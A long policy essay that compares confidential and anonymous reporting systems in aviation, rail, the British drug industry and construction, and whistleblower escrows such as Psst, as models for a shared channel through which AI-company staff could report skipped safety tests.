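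CIRAS received 250 confidential reports in the year to April 2020, according to its *Here's what people told us about in 2019/2020*, while ASRS received 107,879 in 2019. The industries differ in size, and railway workers get no penalty waiver for reporting. CIRAS also describes itself as a safety net and tells members it isn't meant to replace their own channels. It doesn't seem to have published a more recent total, or the share of reports that led a company to act, so its effect on safety is hard to judge.

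CIRAS tracks whether people raised a concern inside their company before reporting it to CIRAS, which FINRA and Lloyd's don't report. If an AI channel did the same, its records could show which companies' internal channels were failing.

Health and wellbeing was the most common subject of reports in 2019–20, followed by equipment. More recently, it has been rules and procedures. CIRAS's *Periodic insights 25 26* explains that these reports describe workplaces that have drifted away from company rules or the RSSB rule book. In one case, staff were following a dispatching procedure in several ways. Ana's complaint about the launch checklist is similar.

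Train crew sent CIRAS the largest share of its reports in 2025/26. Operations managers, a category that includes heads of safety and technical leads, were also among the five most common kinds of reporter. This suggests that even some people with authority inside a company want a way to report concerns outside it.

Outsiders can learn little about individual CIRAS cases. CIRAS's *Concern that safety hazards could go unreported* (July 2025) is about staff perceptions of a reporting app and a shortage of resources, but only members can read more than its title. NASA, by contrast, lets anyone search its database. Restricting access may make companies more willing to answer frankly, but it prevents journalists and researchers from checking the quality of the answers.

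### Three weaknesses and the replies to them

People choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens. NASA acknowledges this and says that people sometimes treat its reports as a representative sample anyway. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. As with the banks' hotlines, an AI developer might receive no reports because its teams are careful or because they are afraid to report.

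Supporters of confidential reporting usually argue that a channel can find hazards without measuring how common they are. One report of a misleading chart is enough reason to check it. Reynard adds that reports that seem trivial alone can point to a serious problem when analysts combine them. An AI reporting body could likewise treat a report as a reason to ask every developer about a practice, and avoid ranking developers by the number of complaints.

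Companies may also answer defensively. ASRS once sent an alert about procedures on the ramp, the area where aircraft park, at Charlotte airport in North Carolina. An FAA representative replied that the airport already knew, and that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. That may well be true, but it does little to explain why the mistake was easy to make, and ASRS has no power to investigate further.

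CIRAS partly remedies this by sending the company's answer back to the person who complained, who works there. If a train company claims that it has retrained its dispatchers, that person knows whether it has and can contact CIRAS again. The company can still lie, but doing so is riskier. This would work well for Ana, who would know if her company falsely claimed to have tested the final version.

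The third weakness is dependence on members' fees. A channel funded this way has to keep its members happy, and they may not value criticism. In CIRAS's *Our members survey*, 45% of respondents said the articles in its newsletter were relevant, and another 39% said they sometimes were. Members also asked to see more of the reporting data. That request is reasonable, but members might also want the channel to question them less.

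CIRAS has around 2,000 members, so it could probably withstand losing one that it had annoyed. If an AI channel had six members of equal size and one left, the channel would lose a sixth of its income and that company's staff would lose access to it. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years' fees in advance. Public funding removes the members' leverage but has its own problems, as the flat funding of ASRS shows.

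Companies may not join a reporting system even when its operator is neutral and publicly funded. NASA also runs a version of ASRS for American railroads, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, with the Federal Railroad Administration. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's approval, but the rail system depended on companies agreeing to take part, as an AI channel run by a trade association would.

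### AI proposals that cite aviation

People who want better reporting of AI accidents often point to ASRS, though most of them have reports from companies in mind. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which the Federation of American Scientists published in June 2024, three weeks after the Right to Warn letter, proposed that Congress create a national hub for AI incidents at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. It suggested placing the hub in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works closely with AI companies but does not regulate them, much as NASA, which runs ASRS, does not regulate airlines.

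Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report to the hub. Contributors could give their names only to its staff, and might get fuller access to other people's reports in return. Croxton and colleagues thought confidentiality would not be enough for employees, so they called for a separate ban on retaliation, like the one in a California bill then under debate. They also wanted to avoid punishing organisations that volunteered information, but noted that whistleblower cases are different.

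Confidentiality protects a company that reports its own accident, but an employee who reports her company needs protection from that company. People who recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can easily miss this difference.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting schemes run outside the regulator. Their study does not cover whistleblowing. They found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible, because the two goals require opposite designs. A promise of no punishment encourages more people to report their own mistakes, but it does not help someone who wants the company penalised.

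They also doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI. Developers compete fiercely and keep details of their models and training data secret, and no agreed vocabulary exists for classifying AI incidents, which would make the coding stage harder. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes but hardly exist in the AI industry. Even in aviation one channel has not been enough: the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim.

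Aviation has separate protection for information that organisations share. In October 2026, the FAA finalised an order that generally prevents the public from using freedom-of-information requests to obtain safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that participants submit through the US Aviation Safety Team (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The team is a partnership between government and industry. The order excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct, and does not change ASRS. An AI trade association could arrange something similar for its members' incident reports, subject to the law on legal privilege, but this would not help Ana.

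### When the hazard is a management decision

When a pilot misreads a chart, she and her airline usually both want a better chart. Ana, however, wants a test that may delay a launch, and the people who would have to approve the test may already have decided against it.

Still, workers in transport do use confidential channels to complain about management. CHIRP, a British charity, has run a confidential scheme for aviation since 1982 and also covers shipping. Its annual report lists fatigue and company management policies among the subjects of its aviation reports (CHIRP, 2025). One item it published in 2025 is titled "Management culture within the airline". On the railways, reports of intentional rule-breaking rose slightly early in the 2025/26 financial year, according to CIRAS's *Periodic reporting insights*. Neither organisation's published summaries show how often management changed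 its mind.

The penalty waiver would help AI staff only with honest mistakes. If her company promised leniency like the FAA's, an engineer who forgot to schedule the second test could report the lapse and keep her job. A manager who skipped the test to protect the launch date would not qualify, because he acted deliberately. Ana has broken no rule, so she doesn't need the waiver.

If she reported to an AI version of ASRS nine days before the launch was due, the analysts might take a week to read her report, leaving two days. They could phone her but not her company. They could then warn every developer that further training can make an old test result worthless. The warning would be useful, but it probably wouldn't stop this launch.

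An AI version of CIRAS would put the question to her company, which is what she needs. But the company would still suspect the six people who knew about the test, and it might not reply until after the launch unless the scheme's members had agreed on a deadline for urgent cases.

Removing the company's name also does more harm in AI than in aviation. The name of the airline hardly matters if the problem is a faded marking or a confusing chart, because any crew could make the same mistake. But if a chief executive has decided to release a model without its final test, people outside the company can't use a report to object unless it names the company. A shared AI body could keep two versions of each report, one with the company's name for the few people who can press for an answer and one without it for the rest of the industry. It would have to tell reporters who would see each version before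 they wrote anything, because some would agree only to the version without the name.

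## A trade association that rules on complaints from rivals' staff: the British drug industry

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) judges complaints that a drug company has broken the British drug industry's code of practice. The code mainly covers how companies promote prescription medicines and deal with doctors, pharmacists and patient groups. Anyone can complain, including a company's own staff and its competitors. The PMCPA publishes rulings that name the company, whereas NASA removes company names from the safety reports it publishes.

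The PMCPA is part of a trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). It is therefore a direct test of the objection that an association can't judge the companies that pay for it.

### How the PMCPA is kept apart from the association

The PMCPA is legally a division of the ABPI, whose board includes member companies and appoints the PMCPA. The rules in the PMCPA's *1 Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority* are meant to keep that board out of individual cases. The PMCPA's chief executive reports to the ABPI's president on administration but not on decisions about complaints. Staff who used to work for a drug company can't handle cases about that company for at least three years.

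An Appeal Board hears appeals, receives a report on every case and can add penalties. An independent lawyer chairs it. The other members are up to eight independent members, including doctors, pharmacists, a nurse and a patient representative, and up to eight drug company executives. The independent members must outnumber the executives in every case. The ABPI appoints all the members and has done so through its governance committee since May 2024, according to PMCPA's *Information about membership of the Code of Practice Appeal Board* (2025). The ABPI must consult the medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), about the independent members.

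AstraZeneca, GSK and Pfizer all had executives on the Appeal Board in 2025. All three are also on the PMCPA's list of companies that breached Clause 2, which covers conduct likely to bring discredit on the industry, in cases that began in 2024, so having an executive on the board evidently doesn't protect a company from being found in breach.

Companies pay for the system through a levy and charges. The levy, which ABPI members pay, came to no more than about £45,000 for the largest companies in 2025. A company also pays a charge for each matter it loses, whether it was accused of breaking the code or had complained about a rival. Charges brought in £1.64 million that year and the levy £1.23 million, out of a total income of £3.06 million. If the largest member left, the PMCPA would lose a levy worth less than 2% of its income.

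The drawback is that the PMCPA earns more when it rules against companies. This has no obvious effect on its decisions, since the share of cases in which it found a breach has been falling.

### From complaint to published ruling

Suppose Ana works for a British drug company. A reviewer certified a brochure for doctors, but the marketing team then rewrote it and nobody certified the final version. The code requires companies to certify promotional material, so Ana can point to a rule that every member has accepted. AI companies have no such common code for their safety tests.

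Ana fills in a form on the PMCPA's website. The PMCPA encourages her to try her company's own whistleblowing procedure first but does not insist on it, according to its *5 Actions on Complaints*. A case preparation manager decides whether the complaint shows a possible breach. If the manager rejects it, Ana can usually ask an independent referee to review the decision. If the manager accepts it, he or she writes to the head of Ana's company, who has 15 working days to answer.

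If the manager then sees a case to answer, a panel of at least two other PMCPA staff judges it. Ana has to prove that a breach is more likely than not. The PMCPA says it is "not an investigatory body". It can ask both sides for more information but, unlike FINRA, has no legal power to demand documents.

A company that loses must promise in writing to stop the conduct and take all possible steps to avoid repeating it. In 2025, the charge for ABPI members was £5,000 a matter if they accepted the ruling, or £13,000 if they appealed and lost. Ana's company would pay £15,000 if it lost on three matters and accepted the rulings, or £39,000 if it appealed all three and lost. The PMCPA says these charges are not fines. They would hardly matter to a large drug company, which probably worries more about the published report.

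Either side can appeal. Companies appealed in 28 of the cases that began between 2022 and 2024, and won outright in 12. Complainants appealed in eight cases and partly succeeded in five, but never won outright. Eight appeals are too few to show bias, and companies can usually afford better legal advice, which could also explain the difference.

The process is slow enough that doctors might have thrown Ana's brochure away before anyone ruled on it. Cases that began in 2024 took an average of 52 weeks, or 66 if someone appealed. The PMCPA cut its open complaints from 155 to 81 during 2025, and in the *2025 Annual Report* its chief executive, Fell (2026), expects better figures for that year's complaints. Companies that admit a breach straight away can use a shorter procedure, but only five of the complaints received in 2025 went through it.

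### How anonymous complainants and employees fare

The PMCPA promises not to give a complainant's name to the company without permission. An older version of its *Constitution and Procedure* made that promise only to individuals from outside the industry, so employees are now better protected.

But the PMCPA asks individual complainants whether they work, or used to work, for the company or a competitor. It tells the company the answer and normally prints it in the case report, so Ana's employer would learn that one of its staff had complained. The complaint rules don't forbid the company to look for her, as the chief executive of Barclays looked for his letter-writer. If the company can't answer the complaint without details that might identify her, she can refuse to let the PMCPA share them, but the PMCPA may then drop the case.

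Ana could complain anonymously instead. The PMCPA accepts anonymous complaints but warns that it may give their evidence less weight. In 2025, of the 58 complaints about drug companies from people it could not contact, 19 went forward, compared with 81 of the 134 from people it could. Some of those 58 may have been weaker complaints, but the PMCPA also had no way to ask the complainants for missing details.

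The table shows who made the complaints that went forward each year. The last column shows the complaints about drug companies that the PMCPA stopped in 2025, either immediately or after the company replied.

| Complainant | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Stopped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 68 | 83 | 61 | 31 |
| Members of the public | 16 | 9 | 12 | 28 |
| Competing companies | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
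| Companies reporting themselves | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Former employees or contractors | 13 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Current employees or contractors | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Others and unknown | 12 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| Total | 130 | 119 | 100 | 92 |

Complaints from current and former staff that went ahead fell from 23 in 2023 to two in 2025, when the PMCPA stopped 11 of the 13 it received. The PMCPA doesn't explain why it stopped so many of them, but its most common reasons for stopping any complaint at the start are a lack of evidence and matters outside the code.

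More employees may be complaining than the table suggests, because the PMCPA classifies people by how they describe themselves. It had not confirmed the profession of 46 of the 61 people listed as health professionals in the 2025 column. Many drug company employees are doctors or pharmacists and could truthfully call themselves health professionals. They also have a good reason not to name their employer, since the PMCPA would pass that information on.

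The PMCPA found at least one breach in 74% of the cases that began in 2022, 65% of those from 2023 and 58% of those from 2024. It doesn't publish these rates by type of complainant, so outsiders can't tell whether employees' complaints are more accurate than other people's.

Punishment rarely goes beyond the charge and the written promise. The Appeal Board can order an audit, make a company recover its material or publish a correction, reprimand it publicly, or report it to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it. Of the 119 cases from 2024, two led to reprimands and two to audits, and the Appeal Board reported no company to the ABPI's board.

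### The Novo Nordisk suspension

In June 2021, someone who claimed to be a concerned health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post. A training company was offering health professionals a free course on running a weight-loss service. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Saxenda, was paying for the course.

According to PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3525/6/21 Complainant v Novo Nordisk* (2025), Novo had agreed to fund course places for up to 13,000 people over two years. It also paid for a patient group direction, a document that let those who completed the course supply Saxenda without a separate prescription for each patient. The complainant called this a bribe.

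Novo denied every allegation. It said the training company controlled the content and outside lawyers had approved payment for the directions. It also called the complaint malicious and defamatory, and asked how the PMCPA had checked the complainant's identity. Novo believed the complaint arose from two recent employment tribunal cases, and that one of the people behind it might be acting with a new employer, another drug company.

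The panel examined the contract and the training slides, which Novo had supplied. Under the contract, Novo's staff would attend the sessions and receive the names of participants to follow up. The slides described Saxenda in much more detail than they did two competing drugs. The panel concluded that the course was in effect promotion for Saxenda.

The burden of proof was lighter in practice than it sounds. The complainant had no copy of the slides, but the complaint only had to be specific enough for the PMCPA to ask Novo for the right documents. The complainant's motive also mattered little, because the terms of the contract would be the same even if a bitter former employee and a rival were behind the complaint.

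Novo accepted two of the breaches and lost its appeal against the others. In the PMCPA's *Public Reprimand Novo Nordisk 3525*, the Appeal Board criticised Novo for failing to recognise that it had paid for a large, disguised promotional campaign. It was also concerned that unbalanced information about side effects could put patients at risk. It reported Novo to the ABPI's board, which ordered an audit.

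In March 2023, 21 months after the complaint, the board suspended Novo for two years. The ABPI said it had imposed such a serious sanction only eight times in 40 years. The previous case was Astellas UK in 2016, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. Novo lost its place on the ABPI's board and its access to ABPI briefings. It could keep selling its medicines, but it still had to obey the code, undergo further audits and report on its progress every quarter.

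A year later, the board still had serious concerns about Novo's culture and about whether its global management had taken the case seriously enough. In March 2025, the board voted unanimously to readmit the company. The ABPI (2025) said audits had shown clear and sustained improvement.

Novo's record in the meantime was mixed. The PMCPA reprimanded it for failing to disclose payments of almost £8 million to the healthcare sector, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*. Novo blamed human error. It had found the payments while reviewing its own compliance systems and admitted the breach voluntarily, which suggests that the suspension was having some effect. In another case, brought by an anonymous complainant, the panel ruled that Novo's support for pharmacy chains' weight-loss services had brought discredit on the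 industry, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk scolded by UK drug marketing watchdog over sponsorship*.

The ABPI board that decided to suspend Novo included other drug companies. Competition law aside, they could be suspected of wanting to hurt a competitor or protect an ally. Since October 2024, the board has had to accept the Appeal Board's recommendation to suspend or expel a company unless the recommendation contains an error or is clearly disproportionate. This gives the Appeal Board's independent majority much more say over the heaviest penalty.

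### Complaints as a commercial weapon

Drug companies have a commercial reason to complain about each other, because a company that wins a complaint can publicly embarrass a competitor and force it to withdraw an advertisement.

The PMCPA makes it harder for a company to complain about a rival. The head of the company must sign or authorise the complaint, which has to state the clauses the rival is alleged to have broken. The company must first offer the rival talks at a senior level, and can complain only if the rival refuses or the talks fail. If the complaint fails, the company pays the charges. The PMCPA received only ten such complaints in 2025.

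These conditions don't apply when a rival's employee complains as an individual. The PMCPA asks complainants about links to competitors, but it has little means of checking their answers and can't ask anyone who leaves no contact details. One person made 55 complaints in 2020, according to the trade magazine article *ABPI Code of Practice News & Trends*. Nobody has shown that this person worked for a competitor, but a company named in one of the complaints might well wonder whether they did. In 2025, the four most frequent complainants made 29 of the 262 complaints.

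The PMCPA can also reject a complaint that closely resembles one it has already decided. Since June 2025, it has been testing a time limit for complaints of two years, or six months for social media, with exceptions for matters such as patient safety. By August 2026, it had rejected only three complaints under the limit, so old grievances don't seem to be a large part of its work.

Some complaints from rivals are useful. A competitor's staff know how the industry markets its drugs and will notice tricks that a busy doctor would miss. Researchers at one AI company might similarly be the first to notice flaws in another's published safety claims. An AI body could copy the PMCPA's conditions for complaints from companies but treat individuals differently. It could ask a reporter who employs her and keep the answer confidential. The body would then know about a possible grudge, and Ana's company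 would not learn that the report came from inside. The company would lose the chance to point out a reporter's bias, but the Novo case suggests that this matters less when the body can see the documents.

### What the published rulings reveal, and what they miss

The case reports set out the complaint, the company's defence and the panel's reasons, so a reader who thinks the PMCPA was too lenient can identify where. Readers can also check whether a company has kept its promises. After the Novo ruling, a complainant searched online and found material about the course still available, which led to another case, the PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3754/3/23*. A similar body for AI would sometimes have to withhold technical details, because explaining why a safety test was inadequate could reveal a model's weaknesses.

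Published rulings don't reveal problems that nobody complained about. Novo found its undisclosed payments through its own review, and a company with less reason to look might never have found them. The PMCPA can already examine samples of promotional material without a complaint. In an August consultation, PMCPA (2026) proposed extending these checks to companies' other materials and activities, as part of a plan to become more proactive.

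The same consultation dealt with companies that leave the PMCPA while a complaint is still open. They can do this at present, and the PMCPA has sometimes been unable to recover its costs. The PMCPA wants departing companies to remain liable for complaints it received before they gave notice, and aims to bring in the new rules in early 2027. An AI association could put the same term in its membership contract. But a drug company that leaves still has to answer to the MHRA, which enforces the law on advertising medicines, whereas if an AI developer left, there might be no regulator with the power to take up the complaint.

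## Keeping reporters from being identified: the construction blacklist and later designs

The PMCPA tells a drug company when one of its staff has complained, and relies on the company not to hunt for that person. From 1993 to 2009, large companies in British construction ran a shared body, the Consulting Association, to keep workers it had listed out of jobs. It held files on about 3,200 people, some of whom had complained about safety. It wasn't a reporting channel, but competing companies paid for it and it stored information about individuals, and both could be true of a shared channel for AI.

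### How the blacklist worked

The association took over files from the Economic League, an older organisation that had kept records on people it considered disruptive. When the League closed in 1993, a group of construction companies wanted to keep sharing information about workers. The Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment*, an interim inquiry report published in April 2013, names Balfour Beatty, Kier, John Laing and Sir Robert McAlpine among the association's founders. A McAlpine director was the first chairman. Some members objected to buying the League's construction files because they contained political information, but Ian Kerr, who ran the new association, persuaded them that no other database was available.

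Suppose a builder needed 20 electricians and 50 applied. A personnel clerk faxed the 50 names to Kerr's office, and he checked them against his cards. He then phoned the clerk to say everyone was clear, or everyone except a certain person. He told only the company's main contact, a senior manager, what was on that person's card. Members paid an annual fee, at first £3,500, plus between £1 and £2.20 for each name, so this check would have added at most £110.

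The member companies also supplied the information on the cards, and many entries were gossip. Extracts that the Scottish Affairs Committee published describe one man who "showed signs of militancy over safety" after he was hired, and another who had raised health and safety issues with his site manager. Other cards recorded that someone was a safety representative or had taken part in a safety strike.

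One card describes a worker who asked, through a friend who was a project manager, why a company had turned him down in 2005. The friend told the company that the worker was one of the best on the site. The company decided to "note and monitor".

Workers had no right to see or challenge their files, and most could only guess that the files existed. Alan Wainwright, a former employee of several construction companies, told the committee that he raised concerns with one of them about its use of the association. He said this put him on a blacklist and he couldn't find work.

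Kerr argued that he ran a reference service, since having a name on a card did not automatically mean losing a job. The committee called this "evasive wordplay". It accepted that the service was legal at first but said it was illegal by the end.

### The raid, the penalties and the settlements

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, learned of the association from a Guardian article in 2008. In February 2009 its investigators searched Kerr's office in Droitwich and seized the card index. The ICO's *Construction employment deny list* says the raid was the beginning of the end of a 30-year conspiracy. The 30 years include those under the Economic League.

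The penalties were small. Kerr received a £5,000 fine, which Sir Robert McAlpine paid. The ICO ordered 14 member companies to stop using the database, but took no further action against any company because it was satisfied that the practice had ended.

The ICO was also slow to find the victims. After the raid, about 2,400 people phoned to ask whether they were in the files. The ICO confirmed that 198 of them were, about 6% of the people listed. It didn't initially write to the others in the files because many of the addresses were old or incomplete.

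Civil claims cost the companies far more. Leigh Day's *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* (2016) reports that they apologised in open court on 11 May 2016. Leigh Day had represented 116 members of the GMB union, who received £5.4 million, an average of about £47,000 each. Another union, Unite, won more than £10 million for 256 workers, according to The Independent. GMB (2016) estimated that all the settlements came to about £75 million for 771 claimants, including legal costs. The claimants were roughly a quarter of the people in the files, and they had waited seven years since the raid.

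Some blacklisted workers could not win in court. An employment tribunal rejected Dave Smith's claim against the builder Carillion, although Carillion accepted that he had been blacklisted. Smith had worked for Carillion through a subcontractor, so the company was not legally responsible for him as an employer.

### Fewer employers, greater danger

The Consulting Association needed thousands of cards because its members were hiring many people they had never met. It had more than 40 users, but an electrician on its list could still look for work with a small local builder who wasn't one of them. An AI safety researcher has far fewer potential employers. If there are six frontier developers, a manager who wants to keep someone out of the field needs to persuade only five others, and probably knows some of them already.

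A blacklist passed on in conversation would also be harder to discover, because it would leave no record like the card index the ICO seized. A researcher turned down by all six companies could not easily tell whether that was a coincidence.

Some researchers are scarce enough to have protection that the electricians never had. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that good AI researchers are so valuable and hard to replace that companies would hesitate to fire dozens of them at once. This seems right for a group of leading researchers, but a single engineer has much less protection, and a compliance officer or junior tester has even less. A company can also decline to hire someone without the publicity that a dismissal would bring.

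A shared channel could increase the risk of blacklisting if it kept a list of everyone who had ever reported, because a blacklister could use that list. Its operators should therefore never answer a member's questions about individuals, even innocent questions such as whether a job applicant has used the channel. They should also delete names when they no longer need them, as NASA does with pilots' reports. Giving reporters the right to see their own files would also help, since secrecy allowed gossip in the construction blacklist to go uncorrected for decades.

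### Twelve people who knew

Suppose an engineer reports that her company cut short the safety tests on a training run code-named Heron, which only 12 people there know about. If the receiver removes her name but sends the company the rest of the report, the company can still narrow the source down to those 12 people.

The report also says that a manager approved the cut at a Tuesday meeting, which seven of the 12 attended, according to the calendar. It quotes a test score from a file that five of the 12 had opened, according to the server logs. Three people did both, so the company's chance of guessing correctly has risen from one in 12 to one in three before it has questioned anyone. If one of the three objected at the meeting, she will be the first suspect.

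Privacy researchers call data k-anonymous if every record matches at least *k* people on the details an outsider could use to identify them. Here *k* fell from 12 to 3. The measure can still overstate the reporter's safety, because it counts all three suspects equally, while the company will suspect some of them more than others.

An intake officer can enlarge the group of possible senders by removing details. If she writes "a recent training run" and leaves out the meeting and the score, perhaps 150 people could have sent the report. But the company can then truthfully reply that it doesn't know which run she means. She could also rewrite the report in her own words, as CIRAS staff do, which would hide the engineer's writing style but not what the engineer knew.

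A better approach is for the body to ask a question that doesn't depend on the report, such as requesting the safety test records of every training run in the past six months, which would include Heron's. This would work only if it made such requests regularly, including when nobody had complained. Otherwise, the company would know from each request that someone had complained. It may well try to find that person, as Barclays did when its chief executive had the bank's security staff trace an anonymous letter.

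In Ana's case, the body could ask every developer whether it had tested the final version of each model due for release that month. Her company would then have less reason to suspect the six people who knew about the skipped test. But the body would need an answer within days, and a nine-day deadline would make the request look less routine.

### Waiting for a second report

A reporting escrow is meant to protect the first person to come forward by ensuring that she isn't the only one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) set out the idea in *Information Escrows*, with sexual harassment as their main example. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same man. They also discuss escrows for whistleblowing in companies and government.

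Callisto, a non-profit, built an escrow of this kind for American college students. Its Vault matches reports using identifiers that belong to one person, such as a phone number or social media account, so it can link reports from two students who describe the same attacker differently. The Hollywood Commission, a non-profit formed after the #MeToo scandals, extended the approach to an industry with many employers. It designed its platform, MyConnext, to let film and television workers record incidents and report them to participating companies and unions. It also planned an option to hold a report until someone else named the same person. Film crews often change employers, so a studio's own hotline could miss that a supervisor has harassed people at several studios. It is not clear how many people have used MyConnext or whether it has produced a match.

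Safety concerns at an AI company are harder to match than phone numbers, which can be compared exactly. One engineer may describe a skipped test and another a rushed launch without realising that they are talking about the same decision.

### Psst and its digital safe

Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, offers an escrow to people who work at technology companies or in the US government. In August 2025 it had five employees and a network of outside lawyers, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). Its money came from a private technology foundation and individual donors, so the companies its users complain about do not fund it as a group. Those companies also haven't promised to answer its questions.

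A user writes down her concern on a personal device, not a work one, and deposits it in Psst's "safe". According to Psst, she can then ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, ask to hear from one only if another deposit matches hers, or store a dated record that nobody else sees. The last option would suit an employee who wants proof of what she knew and when, without telling anyone yet.

Her device encrypts the deposit before sending it, so someone who broke into Psst's database would find unreadable text. Only Psst's legal team holds the key. But Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so the team can look for matches. These tags alone could be sensitive, because a thief who saw a deposit labelled with a frontier developer and a small department would know that somebody there was worried, even without being able to read the concern.

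Psst's lawyers match deposits by hand. Psst says that users can tag a deposit with the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and the lawyers compare these tags. If two deposits appear to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check and then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both choose to work together. Psst says that legal privilege covers these conversations because users confirm that they are seeking legal advice. The lawyers can help users approach a regulator, Congress or a journalist.

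GIJN reported that Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in an early version of the safe. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson said the system had found at least one match, but most people wanted to talk to a lawyer immediately. The matching had therefore hardly been tested. The demand for lawyers suggests that many users had already decided they needed help and were not just waiting for others with similar concerns.

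Users who choose to wait have to trust the lawyers not to read their deposits early, since the lawyers hold the key. Gibson wants to remove that need. She told TIME that closed language models could do the matching, so that even she wouldn't see a deposit unless it had a match. Before trusting such a system, an engineer at an AI company might want to know who made the model and where it was running.

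### The Harvard prototype

Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a prototype that relies less on trust, built by engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. The user's device encrypts a report for the chosen recipient, then splits it into fragments and sends them to independent servers, which can't read them. Once enough reports about the same company and subject have arrived, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who needs most of them, or some agreed number, to reassemble and decrypt each report. This prevents a single dishonest server from releasing a report early and lets the report go through even if one server fails.

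The lab also worked on how to check that an anonymous reporter works where she says she does, a problem that any shared channel would face. In one method, the system generates a random grocery list. The employee emails it from her work account to her personal account, then uploads the email. Company mail servers normally attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, which proves that the email came from the company. The company sees only an employee sending herself a shopping list. This should keep out most impostors, though a company that knew about the method could search its mail for grocery lists.

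The prototype may match reports too easily. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "fraud" and "AI safety" as examples of the subject tags. Two reports tagged "fraud" at a bank might well be related, but "AI safety" at a frontier developer could cover a skipped biological test, a stolen password and a misleading blog post. Two unrelated reports would then unlock each other, and neither reporter would have the witness she had waited for to support her account. Narrower tags would prevent this but produce fewer matches.

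Both systems also match reports only within a single company. If staff at four developers each reported the same shortcut, none of the reports would match, even though an industry-wide body would most want to find that pattern. An AI channel could run a second search by subject across companies. It would probably have to release a general warning instead of the reports, because a reporter who agreed to be linked with a colleague may not want her report read alongside one from a rival company.

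A company could also probe an escrow by having a loyal employee deposit a false concern about Heron. If a lawyer contacted him about a match, he would know that someone else had deposited a similar concern, though not who. Requiring proof of employment wouldn't stop him, because he does work there. The lawyers could partly defend against this by questioning each depositor before revealing that a match exists.

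### The cost of waiting

An escrow protects a lone reporter by leaving her report unread, which can waste a lot of good information. If each of the 12 people who know about Heron deposits a report with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^12, or 28%, so the chance of at least one deposit is 72%. The chance that exactly one report is deposited, and so goes unread, is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9^11, or 38%, which leaves 34% for two or more. The table also shows what happens if people are more willing to come forward.

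| Chance that each person deposits | At least one deposit | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 34% | 11% |
| 20% | 93% | 73% | 44% |
| 30% | 99% | 91% | 75% |

An ordinary channel that acts on a single report would therefore receive a report about Heron 72% of the time. An escrow that requires two reports would pass them on only 34% of the time if people were equally willing to use both channels. But an escrow is meant to make people more willing to report. If it doubled each person's chance of reporting to 20%, the chance of a match would be 73%, about the same as the ordinary channel's 72%. An escrow that requires three reports would have to nearly triple people's willingness to do as well. There is no good evidence yet on how much an escrow changes the behaviour of AI staff.

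Real witnesses aren't independent. Two friends who discuss the problem over lunch may both deposit that evening, which makes a match much more likely than the table suggests. A manager's warning about leaks could keep all 12 from reporting. Some may also hold back because they assume a colleague has already reported the problem.

Waiting for a match works less well when a concern is urgent. Only five people besides Ana know about the skipped test. If each has a 10% chance of depositing a report about it, she has a 41% chance of ever being matched, and the match would have to come within nine days to affect the launch. She would do better to ask Psst for a lawyer immediately. Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days, which would leave four days before the launch, but the lawyer still couldn't make the company repeat the test.

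A shared AI channel could let reporters set their own conditions for sending a report. Ana might ask it to hold her report for three days and then send it even if nobody else had come forward. For a problem that had lasted months, such as weak protection of a company's models against theft, she might be willing to wait until two colleagues had reported it too. The channel would need to tell her how rarely reports match, because otherwise she might wait for reports that never come.

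### Surveys that hide each answer

The economist Sylvain Chassang and his co-authors have developed another way to protect people, which doesn't require anyone to file a report. Employees answer a survey question such as "Has your team skipped a required safety test in the past six months?" A computer then garbles the answers before recording them: it leaves every "yes" alone but randomly changes a known share of the "no" answers to "yes". An employee whose recorded answer is "yes" can say that the computer changed it.

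The people who run the survey can still work out how common the problem is. If *t* is the true share of "yes" answers and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the computer changes, the recorded share is *t* + *g*(1 − *t*). Turned round, this gives:

true share = (recorded share − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Suppose the computer changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes", and 30% of the recorded answers are "yes". The true share of "yes" answers is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5%. Of every 100 employees, 12 or 13 really said "yes", and the computer added the other 17 or 18.

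Garbling the answers protects employees only partly. If a manager saw the recorded answers, an employee marked "yes" would have a 42% chance of having actually answered "yes", because 12.5 is 42% of 30. That is far from proof, but it is more than three times the 12.5% chance for an employee picked at random. Changing half of the "no" answers would reduce the figure to 22% but make the survey's estimate less precise. The survey's operators should therefore keep individual answers away from managers even after garbling them.

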